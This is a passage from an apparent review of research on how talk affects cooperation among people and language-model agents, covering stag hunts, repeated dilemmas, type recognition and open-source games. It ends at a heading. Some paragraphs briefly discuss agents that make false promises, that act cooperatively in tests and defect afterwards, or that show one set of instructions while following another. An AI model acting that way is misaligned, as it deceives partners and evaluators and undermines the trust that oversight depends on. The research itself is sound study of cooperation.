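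Identity can also affect which messages agents believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents personas and showed them other agents' answers. The agents accepted wrong answers much more often from agents with similar identities than from those with different ones, and this bias grew as the problems became more complex. In a social dilemma, an agent might therefore believe a false "I will contribute 10" because it came from an agent with a similar identity.

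Agents could also treat AI systems as their in-group and people as the out-group. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) adapted Tajfel's design to this case. Agents divided resources between groups, and in one version the out-group was human. The paper describes the resulting bias as dependent on the agents' beliefs, so changing whom an agent thinks it is dealing with could change how it treats them.

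### Could talk create a "we" among agents?

None of these experiments shows that talking strengthens favouritism beyond the effect of a group label. A label alone can make agents favour their group, so a conversation full of "we" and "our team" might too. Even if talking did add to the label's effect, the human evidence suggests that the gain would be smaller than the gain from agreeing on what to do.

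Researchers could find out by repeating the split-group experiment with agents. They could save each conversation and continue it in several ways, with the money going to the agent's own group in one version and to the other group in another. This would let them compare decisions that follow exactly the same conversation, whereas the experimenters working with people had to compare different groups that had held different conversations.

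If talking creates a group identity, agents should give more to the agents they have talked with, even after an unrelated conversation. If agreement matters more, they should carry out the plan they discussed even when it benefits the other group, and an unrelated conversation should have little effect. Researchers could also vary whether group members share a model, a principal or only a team name, to see which kind of shared identity matters.

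Until someone runs such a test, developers who want agents to cooperate have little reason to rely on team spirit. A team name may make agents trust false messages from their own team and cooperate less with everyone else. Having the agents agree on what each will do avoids both problems if everyone affected takes part.

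## Agreeing on a plan

An agreement on what each player will do can raise cooperation even among players who feel no loyalty to one another and no duty to keep their word, as long as each wants to cooperate if the others will. For such players, cooperation by everyone and defection by everyone are both stable, since nobody gains by deviating alone. The difficulty is knowing which to expect, and talking can help players settle on one, which is called equilibrium selection.

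### How a dilemma turns into a stag hunt

A one-shot prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt for players who dislike letting a cooperative partner down. It did for Susan, whose payoff from slacking while Roberto works hard fell to 6.5 because of that dislike. If she thinks he will work hard with probability p, her expected payoff is 7p + 5(1 − p) from working hard and 6.5p + 6(1 − p) from slacking, so she prefers to work hard when p is above 2/3.

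Suppose Susan has no idea what Roberto will do and puts the probability p that he works hard at 1/2. She slacks, and so does Roberto if he reasons the same way, although both would rather work hard together. If a short conversation raises p to 3/4 for each of them, both work hard. This holds even if neither minds breaking a promise, because Susan's decision depends only on what she learns about Roberto from his words, not on what she has said herself.

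In a larger group, a player needs more confidence in each of the others before contributing. Suppose Ann will contribute in a four-player public-goods game only if she thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other three all will. If she thinks each of them is 80% likely to contribute, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is only 51%, so she keeps her tokens. A discussion can raise all three estimates at once, because everyone hears the same proposal and hears the others accept it. This may partly explain why Balliet found that communication had a stronger effect in larger groups.

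*Structuring Communication Effectively* provides causal evidence that agreeing on a plan matters. The researchers replaced free conversation with guided steps to test each step separately and in combination. The step in which groups identified possible strategies and agreed on one raised cooperation the most. When the researchers also made groups aware of the problem and had them ratify their agreement, the groups cooperated about as much as those that talked freely. Ratifying an agreement is close to making a promise, so the result of the full procedure doesn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of promising.

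### A message from one player or from both

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested how many players need to speak in a stag hunt. If both players took the risky action, each earned 1,000 points, but a player who took it alone earned nothing. The safe action always earned 800, so the risk was worth taking only if the other player was more than 80% likely to take it too.

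Without messages, experienced players never reached the better outcome. They reached it 53% of the time when one player could announce a move, and 91% of the time when both could. A one-way message may reassure the listener, but the speaker gets no reply and has to guess whether the listener believed it.

The later stag hunts suggested the opposite, that one message worked better than two. This may be partly because Aumann's objection applied to the payoffs in those games but not to the payoffs here, where a player who intended to play safe earned 800 either way and gained nothing from lying.

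Letting both players send messages can also help less than letting only one do so. In an earlier experiment (1989), Cooper and colleagues used the Battle of the Sexes, where players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. Pairs matched 48% of the time without messages and 95% when one player could announce a move, but only 55% when both announced moves simultaneously. Letting one player propose helps when players disagree about which plan is best, while hearing from everyone helps when they agree on the plan but fear that others won't follow it.

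### The same problem in a repeated game

Repetition can create a coordination problem even for players who care only about their own payoffs. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got 0. The experiment also included random errors, but the logic is easier to see without them.

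Consider a player who cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round. The game lasts five rounds on average, so two such players can expect 5 × 30 = 150 each. Someone who always defects against such a player gets 37 once and 17 in each later round, or 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. If the probability of another round is δ, cooperation pays when

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 7/20. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, give this threshold for an error-free version in which people play against an AI.

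At 0.8, the game is well above the threshold, so cooperation can be stable. But defection by both players is stable too, and a player who doesn't know what to expect faces these total payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until betrayed | 150 | 68 |
| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

This is a stag hunt. Cooperating until betrayed earns 45 more than always defecting if the partner also cooperates until betrayed, and 17 less if the partner always defects. If a fraction q of possible partners cooperate until betrayed and the rest always defect, cooperating until betrayed earns more on average when 45q > 17(1 − q), which means q must be above 17/62, or about 27%.

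The required fraction depends heavily on how long the players expect the game to last:

| Chance of another round | Average number of rounds | Fraction of partners who must cooperate until betrayed |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.35 | under 1.5 | cooperation never pays |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13% |

Talk should therefore matter most when players who can't talk expect too little cooperation from others to risk cooperating themselves, but would expect enough after an agreement. It should matter less in very long games, where even pessimists find cooperation worth trying. In very short games, no reassurance will persuade a player who cares only about the payoffs to cooperate.

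These thresholds assume that the two strategies in the table are the only ones, and they don't account for communication. Andres derived a different threshold for repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players can communicate first. In laboratory experiments, it correctly predicted how cooperation would change in cases where the usual thresholds gave different predictions.

### What talk adds before and during the game

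In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, each action had a 10% chance of appearing as its opposite, so a player who cooperated could appear to have defected. The partner's payoff depended on the apparent action. These errors reduce the gain from cooperating. With the resulting average payoffs, cooperation can be stable only if the chance of another round is at least 0.5, and cooperating until betrayed is worthwhile only if more than 40% of partners do the same.

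Dvorak and Fehrler had 458 participants in Konstanz each play seven games with different partners. Some couldn't communicate, some chatted freely for two minutes before each game, and some also chatted for 40 seconds before every later round. Dvorak and Fehrler also varied what players could see. Some saw both players' actual actions, some saw only the outcomes of both actions, and some saw only the outcome of their partner's action.

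According to the 2018 working-paper version, talk before the game raised cooperation sharply in all three conditions. Whether it stayed high depended on what players could see:

| Players saw | Effect of talk before the game on average cooperation | Fall over 11 rounds with talk before the game only | Fall over 11 rounds with talk every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| both actual actions | +53 points | 10 points | none |
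| how both actions came out | +39 points | 31 points | 8 points |
| how the partner's action came out | +44 points | 35 points | under 1 point |

The opening moves fit the idea that players were uncertain about each other. Among experienced players who saw actual actions but couldn't talk, 38% of opening moves were cooperative. A player who expected this would have been close to indifferent between cooperating and defecting, since the threshold is 40%. When players could chat first, 98% of opening moves were cooperative.

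Players mostly talked about a plan. In the same condition, Dvorak and Fehrler found that 54% of players' chats before the game contained a proposal that both cooperate, and 69% contained an acceptance. Only 4% contained an explicit promise, and threats to punish defection were even rarer. Promise-keeping may still have played a part, because someone who answers "OK" to "let's both cooperate" has arguably given their word. But these players needed it less than players in a one-shot game, because cooperating could earn them more than defecting as long as their partner also cooperated.

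Most pairs agreed to cooperate without agreeing on what to do if something went wrong. When players could see each other's actual actions, they could ignore errors. When they couldn't, they had no way to tell an honest error from a betrayal, and pairs that had talked only once couldn't discuss it. Groups that could talk only once had a similar problem in the experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner.

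Players who could talk every round used the later chats to discuss what had happened. In the condition where they saw only how their partner's action had come out, they reported 45% of apparent defections to the partner. In 31% of cases where a player's own action had come out as a defection, the player claimed to have chosen cooperation, and about three-quarters of these claims were true. Talking every round also helped pairs return to cooperation. When a player had defected and the partner had appeared to defect too, the player cooperated in the next round in 37% of cases if the pair could talk every round, but in only 7% if they had talked just once.

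### Early evidence from language models

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource. In the fishing version, five agents catch fish from a lake each month and can then discuss what to do. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes, so the group can catch half the fish in a full lake every month without depleting it.

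All but the strongest models failed to use the resource sustainably, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents overused it more when Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions, so discussion helped. But most models struggled to work out how their catches would affect the future stock. They did better after considering what would happen if everyone behaved as they did.

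Curvo and colleagues (2025) repeated key parts of the study and confirmed the gap between large and small models. In their runs, large models could sustain the resource without the hint about everyone behaving alike, while small ones couldn't. Agents can't coordinate on a good plan if none of them can find one. This was a serious obstacle for 2024 models but should be a much smaller one for current models.

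### One word between agents

The plan is much easier to find in a stag hunt. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested four agents in this game. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the hare hunters got 3 points each and the stag hunters got nothing. To maximize its expected points, an agent should hunt stag only if the chance that all three others will is above 30%. If their choices are independent and equally likely to be stag, each must have more than about a 67% chance of hunting stag.

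In groups of four different models (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek), the agents never hunted stag without messages. When each agent could first broadcast a single word, they hunted stag 96.7% of the time. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%. The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. "Together" and "cooperate" were less effective, perhaps because they didn't name an action.

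Part of the increase may have come from the prompt rather than the words the agents received. Madmoun and Lahlou told the agents that could communicate to send a message "that will help you coordinate with others", but gave the silent agents no such hint. Some agents might have hunted stag just because the prompt mentioned coordination. The researchers could have checked this by asking agents to choose a word and then not delivering it.

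The same study included a public-goods game in which four agents could pay to punish one another. Each agent had 20 tokens a round, and the marginal per capita return was 0.4, so contributing a token benefited the group but left the contributor worse off. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Madmoun and Lahlou conclude that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

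Another version of the experiment multiplied the pool by 4.0, and contributions rose from 55% to 100%. In the same version, contributions by OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, rose from 0% to 100%. Neither result concerns a social dilemma, because with four players each contributed token returns exactly one token to its owner, who loses nothing by contributing.

The earnings in this version also suggest that the fall in earnings in the first version isn't real. If everyone contributes everything, each agent earns 80 tokens a round, so the reported 480 tokens are exactly six rounds' earnings. The silent agents contributed 55%, so they could earn at most 53 tokens a round, or 318 in six rounds. They earned 457.9, so they must have played more rounds, and ten would fit. If the games with a return of 0.4 had the same lengths, earnings per round rose from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens when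 agents could communicate. Even then, punishment used up most of the gain, since agents that neither contribute nor punish get 20 tokens a round.

Another part of the study suggests that text can also make agents expect less cooperation from each other, the opposite of what a proposal to cooperate seems to do. Some agents first played a series of shorter games, most of them with defection as the only equilibrium. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the results, and the agents read these before playing the punishment game. They earned an average of 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games. Agents that played the same earlier games but read bland advice, such as "Consider your options carefully", earned 251.1. Madmoun and Lahlou found what they call learned pessimism in 62% of the reasoning samples from agents that had read the strategic lessons,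 compared with under 5% for the bland advice.

### Meaning or just more text?

A message could also change an agent's behavior just by adding text to its prompt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* tests this with four small open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 7B. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari had pairs of agents play ten rounds of four games, without telling them the number of rounds. Before each round, agents in half the pairs sent each other one sentence.

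The main measure was how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. Agents also cooperated with each other more often:

| Game | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 72% |
| Snowdrift | 48% | 75% |
| Stag hunt | 56% | 83% |
| Harmony | 58% | 83% |

The increase is nearly the same in all four games, which coordination alone doesn't explain well. In Harmony, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so a player who understands the payoffs needs no reassurance about the partner. If messages worked only by helping agents agree on a plan, they should have made little difference in Harmony.

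Two of the models alternated between actions, which explains much of the result. Without messages, 92% of Qwen agents and 83% of Granite agents changed their action after every round, even in Harmony. Agents choosing at random would switch at most half the time, so this alternation was systematic. Messages largely stopped it, but they had a much smaller effect in Gemma and Falcon, where switching fell by 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points and increased in some settings.

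To find out whether the meaning of the messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues went back to recorded games and changed only the latest message before a decision. They then calculated how likely the model was to switch. Suppose it would cooperate with probability p in one round and r in the next. The chance that the two actions differ is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (r − p)² + p(1 − p) + r(1 − r).

The first term on the right is large when the model's preference changes between rounds, and the other two are large when its choices are close to 50/50. A message can therefore make play steadier by keeping the preference stable or by making each choice less random.

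In Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the chance of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4 points, mainly by making each choice more definite. The real message did this and also kept the model's preference more stable. So some of its effect came from what it said, and some came from having any extra text.

When the researchers presented the irrelevant sentences as a message from the partner, Qwen became 8.2 points more likely to switch. A real message under the same heading did 21.1 points better than an irrelevant one. Real messages also did better in the other three models, by 5 to 10 points. But nonsense from a partner may confuse the models, which would explain part of these differences. Without the heading, irrelevant text steadied Falcon's choices about as much as real messages did. In Gemma and Granite,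 the latest real message was no better than no message at all, so Granite's large improvement over whole games must have come from something else, such as earlier messages or the record of steadier play.

A second test gives better evidence that the models respond to the content of the messages. The researchers varied both the message (cooperative or selfish) and the partner's last move (cooperation or defection). After the partner had cooperated, the selfish message made Gemma 11.9 points more likely to switch than the cooperative one did. After a defection, it made Gemma 24.3 points less likely to switch. The effect wouldn't reverse like this if the messages worked only as filler.

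Lorè and colleagues also found a pattern in the internal activity of each of two models, Qwen and Falcon, that distinguished cooperative messages from selfish ones. They removed it whenever the model chose an action in the prisoner's dilemma. Removing it at one of Qwen's later layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen went back to alternating but still chose each action with high confidence, so the removal didn't just make its play random.

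Steady play therefore depends on something linked to the messages' content. But the cooperative and selfish messages also favoured different actions, so the removed pattern might represent the action instead of the meaning. The researchers also didn't test whether removing a random pattern of the same kind would disrupt play too. Together, the tests show that content matters in these models, most clearly in Qwen, but they don't show that it works by helping two uncertain players settle on a plan.

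### Why this should carry over to agents, and where it stops

There is still more reason to expect the coordination explanation to apply to AI agents than the others, because it requires so little of an agent. The agent only has to understand the payoffs, treat a proposal as some evidence of what the others will do, and act on its own interests. It doesn't need to feel guilt, value its word or identify with its partner. In the repeated game, cooperating with a willing partner is worth 150 and defecting is worth 105, and these payoffs are the same for an AI agent as for a student.

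Training is also less likely to remove this effect. An agent trained to maximise its reward may learn to break promises when keeping them would lower that reward, but the same training rewards following a plan that earns it more. Imitation and training to be agreeable also favour accepting a sensible proposal.

Experiments with agents could test directly whether talk works by helping them coordinate, by varying the chance of another round. With the payoffs above and no errors, agents that maximise their own points can sustain cooperation when that chance is 0.8 but not when it is 0.2. If talk works by coordination, it should raise their cooperation at 0.8 and have little effect at 0.2. Irrelevant messages should have little effect at either level. If agents also cooperate more after talking at 0.2, they must be keeping promises, caring about their partner or responding to the extra text.

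Agreeing on a plan doesn't help when a game has only one stable outcome, as when agents that care only about their own payoffs play a dilemma once or with a known last round. Talk can still help conditional cooperators in these games, but not agents that defect whatever their partner does.

Talk also adds little when agents already follow a plan without it, as most models did when they paid equal shares in the experiment by Huynh and colleagues. One conversation may not be enough when agents can't see exactly what their partners did, for example because a tool failed or a report was incomplete. The human results suggest that such agents should keep a communication channel open and agree in advance on how to respond to an apparent defection.

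Finally, a partner may agree to cooperate without intending to do so. In the repeated game, a player who always defects earns 105 if the partner starts out cooperating and 85 if the partner doesn't, and so has an incentive to accept a proposal to cooperate. If fewer than 27% of the partners who agree will cooperate, a player does better to ignore the agreement and defect from the start.

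## Telling cooperators from free riders

When a partner agrees to cooperate, a player still has to judge whether the partner means it, and conversation may help with that too. Type recognition means telling, from meeting or hearing someone, whether they are likely to cooperate. It matters most to conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate with a willing partner but not with a free rider.

### How confident a player needs to be

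He and colleagues used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose Susan is a conditional cooperator who would lose 5 in guilt by exploiting a cooperative partner, so the 12 is worth only 7 to her. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability p, she expects 8p from cooperating and 7p + 4(1 − p) from defecting, so she prefers to cooperate when p is above 80%.

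Suppose also that 60% of her possible partners are cooperators. If she knows only this, she defects, although she would gladly cooperate with most of them if she knew they were cooperators. Now suppose she meets her partner before choosing and notices a cue, perhaps a frank manner, that 90% of cooperators and 30% of free riders show. Out of 100 partners, 54 cooperators and 12 free riders show it, so seeing it raises her confidence that her partner is a cooperator to 54/66, or about 82%, and she cooperates. If the cue is missing, her confidence falls to about 18%.

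The cue is useful only because free riders show it less often than cooperators do. If both showed it equally often, Susan's confidence would stay at 60%. The cue stops being enough for her well before that, once more than about 34% of free riders show it.

### Separating recognition from commitment

He and colleagues tried to measure how much of the effect of talk comes from this kind of judgement. They compared four conditions, with 276 people in Amsterdam left after excluding pairs who broke the rules or were friends. Players also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely their partner was to cooperate. The last column shows how much higher these estimates were for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected.

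| Before choosing, players | Cooperation | Average estimate after meeting | Cooperators rated higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| had not met | 21% | 34 | 6 |
| met for ten seconds in silence | 24% | 37 | 2 |
| talked for two minutes without promises | 43% | 55 | 16 |
| talked freely for two minutes | 77% | 70 | 37 |

Players in the first condition knew they would meet their partner after choosing, so they had as much reason as the others to worry about facing someone they had cheated. Seeing the partner in silence made no significant difference to cooperation or the accuracy of the estimates.

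In the third condition, players could say anything except a statement that their choice in the game could make false. They could talk about fairness, their studies or their hobbies, but could not say "I will cooperate". Cooperation was 19 percentage points higher than after a silent meeting. Because nobody had made a promise, He and colleagues attribute the difference to type recognition.

Allowing promises added another 34 points, but a promise can both commit the speaker and reassure the listener. To separate these effects, He and colleagues measured how often people cooperated at each level of confidence in the three conditions without promises, then applied those rates to the people who had talked freely. If only their confidence had changed, 62.4% of these people would have cooperated. The actual rate was 14.6 points higher. He and colleagues attribute this difference, which is 26% of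 the total 56-point increase, to commitment and the other 74% to type recognition.

This split assumes that confidence causes cooperation. People who have decided to defect may instead report low confidence in their partner to justify themselves, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They point out that the estimates also predicted the partner's choice, which wouldn't happen if people were only reporting their own plans. This argument is weaker for free talk, where partners tended to make the same choice, so a person's own plan would have predicted the partner's choice too.

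The 74% also includes effects other than telling people apart. If a conversation made everyone equally more optimistic about cooperators and free riders, as agreeing on a plan easily could, the resulting cooperation would still be counted as type recognition. The figure is better read as the share of the increase that comes through greater confidence in the partner, whatever raised it.

Conversation may change people's behaviour as well as reveal it. Players who scored as selfish on a separate test of how they divided money cooperated much less than the others when they chose before meeting. The difference was much smaller or absent in the other conditions, and selfish players who promised to cooperate kept their promise 84% of the time.

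The abstract of the 2017 published version gives no percentages. In it, He and colleagues call commitment an important factor but attribute the largest part of the increase to "type detection", their new name for type recognition.

### How well people judge each other

A partner's sex, age and attractiveness had no detectable effect on the estimates in Amsterdam, but promises had a large effect. Of the 57 people who cooperated after talking freely, 54 (95%) had promised to, compared with 7 (41%) of the 17 who defected. A promise was therefore a somewhat weaker cue than the one in Susan's example. Some people may have cooperated because they had promised, in which case these figures overstate how much promises revealed. Still, most of the free riders didn't promise to cooperate, even though they could have done so without penalty.

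Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the classic test of whether people can tell cooperators from free riders in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They had 99 people talk in groups of three for half an hour, knowing they would play a prisoner's dilemma afterwards. The players then predicted one another's choices more accurately than chance.

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, combined this experiment with five later ones, three of them their own. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for partners who cooperated as for partners who defected (95% interval 1.34 to 3.57). The results varied a lot between experiments, and one found no accuracy. Players also predicted cooperation too often.

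An average judgement of this quality wouldn't be enough for Susan. Suppose she predicts cooperation for 80% of cooperators. With an odds ratio of 2.19, she also predicts cooperation for about 65% of free riders. If 60% of her partners are cooperators, a favourable impression raises her confidence that a partner is a cooperator from 60% to only about 65%. She would need an unusually clear impression, or a promise as well, to get above 80%.

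He and colleagues also cite *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), by Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven, as evidence that people have some ability to recognise cooperators after communication. In that study, women were more likely to cooperate, and attractiveness didn't predict cooperation. But in two studies of game shows with large stakes, contestants' choices matched their partners' no more often than chance, even though they had talked. If contestants could recognise cooperators and wanted to cooperate only with them, their choices should have matched more often.

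How well people can predict who will cooperate probably depends on what they talk about. Sparks and colleagues note that predictions seem less accurate when people don't know that a game will follow, or when they judge someone from a recording. This may be one reason why discussing incomes in Eugene increased cooperation so little.

### Can a language model tell from the messages?

Agents that exchange only text can't read each other's faces or voices, and a free rider can easily write a message that sounds sincere. Many people who plan to defect are reluctant to promise to cooperate, but the agents that Shi and colleagues tested often weren't. If free riders promise as often as cooperators do, a promise leaves Susan's confidence at 60%. Different models can also respond differently to the same announcement, as they did in that experiment's mixed groups.

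A careful reader might still find clues in the text. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having eight open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, predict the moves of 42 people who had played a repeated game similar to the prisoner's dilemma. The players could talk with their partner, a GPT-4o agent, before every move.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model predicted a higher chance of cooperation for a round in which the person cooperated than for one in which the person defected. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored 80% when they saw only earlier moves, 70% when they saw only the dialogue and 79% when they saw both. Adding the dialogue to the earlier moves therefore did not detectably improve the predictions.

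The dialogue did change the predictions, but it helped and hurt about equally. When people had announced a move, the models' accuracy depended on whether they kept to it:

| | Accuracy without the current dialogue | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| People did what they had announced | 76% | 95% |
| People did something else | 65% | 17% |

The models mostly predicted that people would do what they announced. Nearly all the announcements (96%) were of cooperation, and people broke 28% of those, so an announcement did little to distinguish cooperators from defectors. When someone announced a move they hadn't yet made in that game, the models predicted a 69% chance on average that they would follow through, but people did so only 40% of the time.

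According to Zhang and colleagues, Chen and Houser (2017) found that people could tell written promises from empty talk, but overestimated how often writers kept their promises and couldn't reliably tell which promises would be broken. Zhang and colleagues also describe a study by Gonzalez-Fernandez and colleagues, in which GPT-5 predicted choices in one-shot games from the players' messages. GPT-5 was more accurate on average than human forecasters, but much less accurate at predicting defection than cooperation.

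These models were judging people, and Zhang and colleagues had turned reasoning off, so a current model that reasons about another agent might do better. But a free rider could easily exploit a conditional cooperator that trusts announcements this much, just by promising to cooperate.

### Names, records and tests

An agent could learn more about whether a partner will cooperate from the partner's verified model name than from most messages, because some models cooperate far more than others. But instructions can matter as much as the model, as they did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the zero-risk game, so the agent would also need to know the partner's instructions.

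*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that every model it tested except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in a standard one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Telling models how similar their partner was could make them cooperate, although the effect differed greatly between models. This could reflect the argument about exact copies, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its partner will choose.

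But Gemini, Grok and Qwen-30B also cooperated when the prompt stated only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. That prompt contained no information about how similar their partner was, so the mere mention of similarity may have been enough to make them cooperate.

Logs of past behaviour are probably a better guide than messages to whether an agent will cooperate, as they were in the predictions that Zhang and colleagues studied. They help only if the agent still runs on the same model with similar instructions and can't escape a bad record by taking a new name. The other agents also have to use the record sensibly, which the models in *CoopEval* often didn't.

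Developers could instead test an agent before deployment and publish the results, but this has limits. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove that mutual defection is the only stable outcome in a prisoner's dilemma if each player can switch to any other action without changing anything its partner can observe. A cooperator could then be swapped for a free rider that looks identical, and the free rider would earn a higher payoff because the partner would go on cooperating. The outcome is the same as if the players knew nothing about each other.

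An agent that can tell a test from a real interaction can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. Test results are therefore good evidence of how an agent will behave only if the test and the real situation look the same to it.

### Programs that can read each other

Transparency works better when players can see what determines a partner's choice. In an open-source game, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing a move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, two CliqueBots get 8 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 4, so neither player gains by switching.

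CliqueBot is fragile, however, because it defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does but has one line written differently. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") avoids this by searching for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one, so no program can exploit it. When two DupocBots meet, the reasoning looks circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

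*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) showed that two programs that each look for a proof that the other will cooperate do cooperate if they can search for long enough. This follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, which says that a system can prove a statement if it can prove that the statement would be true if it had a proof. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists and both can find it.

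Duclaux and colleagues also simulated eight programs with only partial information about each other, letting those that earned more become more common. Like Susan, some versions cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident that they faced a suitable partner. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that it removed, from 0 to 1. With the 80% requirement, mutual defection was the only stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. Programs that needed only 50% confidence cooperated at 0.14, while those that required certainty needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, but the jump suggests that a little more information can sometimes greatly increase cooperation.

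Real programs are harder to analyse. In a 2013 tournament where entrants' programs could read one another's code, the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Language models are much better at predicting what a program will do from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code.

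Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play for them. Between games, the agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions to avoid deception, some to deceive when that would raise their payoff, and some only to maximise their payoff. The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. But when the researchers simulated which types would spread, both cooperative and deceptive populations were stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. The researchers didn't compare these games with games in which the code was hidden, so they can't show how much being able to read it increased cooperation. The programs also read their opponent's code most in the first game and relied more on past results later.

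Agents can make their strategies readable without writing code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, ran a tournament between nine strategies written in plain English. In each game, a language model read both players' strategies and worked out whether the deciding player's strategy implied splitting 60 units equally or taking them all. The winner, Mirror, shared only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always took everything came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. Conditional strategies had an advantage because seven of the nine were conditional and most of those rewarded one another.

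When two Mirrors meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their documents. Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the rules, chose sharing, so the cooperation depended on its interpretation as well as on the strategies. Two other models each agreed with at least 78 of its 81 decisions. Misreadings could still do a lot of damage, because with these payoffs a player gains about five times as much when the other player shares as it loses by sharing.

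Unlike cheap talk, Glass's documents determine what the player does, so a free rider can't submit a cooperative document and then take the money. An ordinary agent, however, can show its partner one set of instructions and follow another. Readable strategies would work between deployed agents only if someone both sides trust confirmed which model and instructions each agent is actually running.

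## People talking with an AI partner

People may cooperate because they dislike breaking promises or letting a partner down. When a person talks with an AI partner, the AI may not have these motives, and the person may not feel bound by them when dealing with a machine.

### The machine penalty

People often cooperate less with a machine than with another person, even though they expect both to be equally cooperative. Psychologists call this drop in cooperation the machine penalty. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from a study published in 2021. Each participant played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma or trust game with a person or an AI agent, and nobody could communicate.

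In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of the American participants cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI agent. They expected similar cooperation from both, so pessimism about machines doesn't explain the gap. They felt bad about exploiting a cooperative person but not a cooperative machine, which corresponds to a lower g for machines in the formula for guilt aversion.

Participants in Japan cooperated as much with AI partners as with human ones, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The drop in cooperation with AI partners therefore seems to depend on how people feel about machines, which differs between countries.

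Reduced guilt may not be the whole explanation. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found that people made decisions that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. This happened in all five games, including a coordination game, where people have less reason to exploit a partner.

### Preset phrases and a learning algorithm

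Before language models could hold a conversation, *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) tested whether simple messages would help people cooperate with an algorithm called S#. S# first works out a set of strategies from the rules of the game. It then looks for strategies that could earn as much as it estimates is achievable and that fit its partner's latest proposal, and follows one of them for several rounds before choosing again. The chosen strategy also determines which phrases S# sends from a fixed list.

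In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including a prisoner's dilemma, with one another and with the algorithm S#. Preset messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. S# sent more threats and hostile phrases than people did, yet many participants couldn't tell it from a person.

However, the screen hid the partner's identity. The experiment shows that an algorithm's messages can work, but people might respond differently if they knew they were dealing with a machine.

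### Free conversation with GPT-5.2

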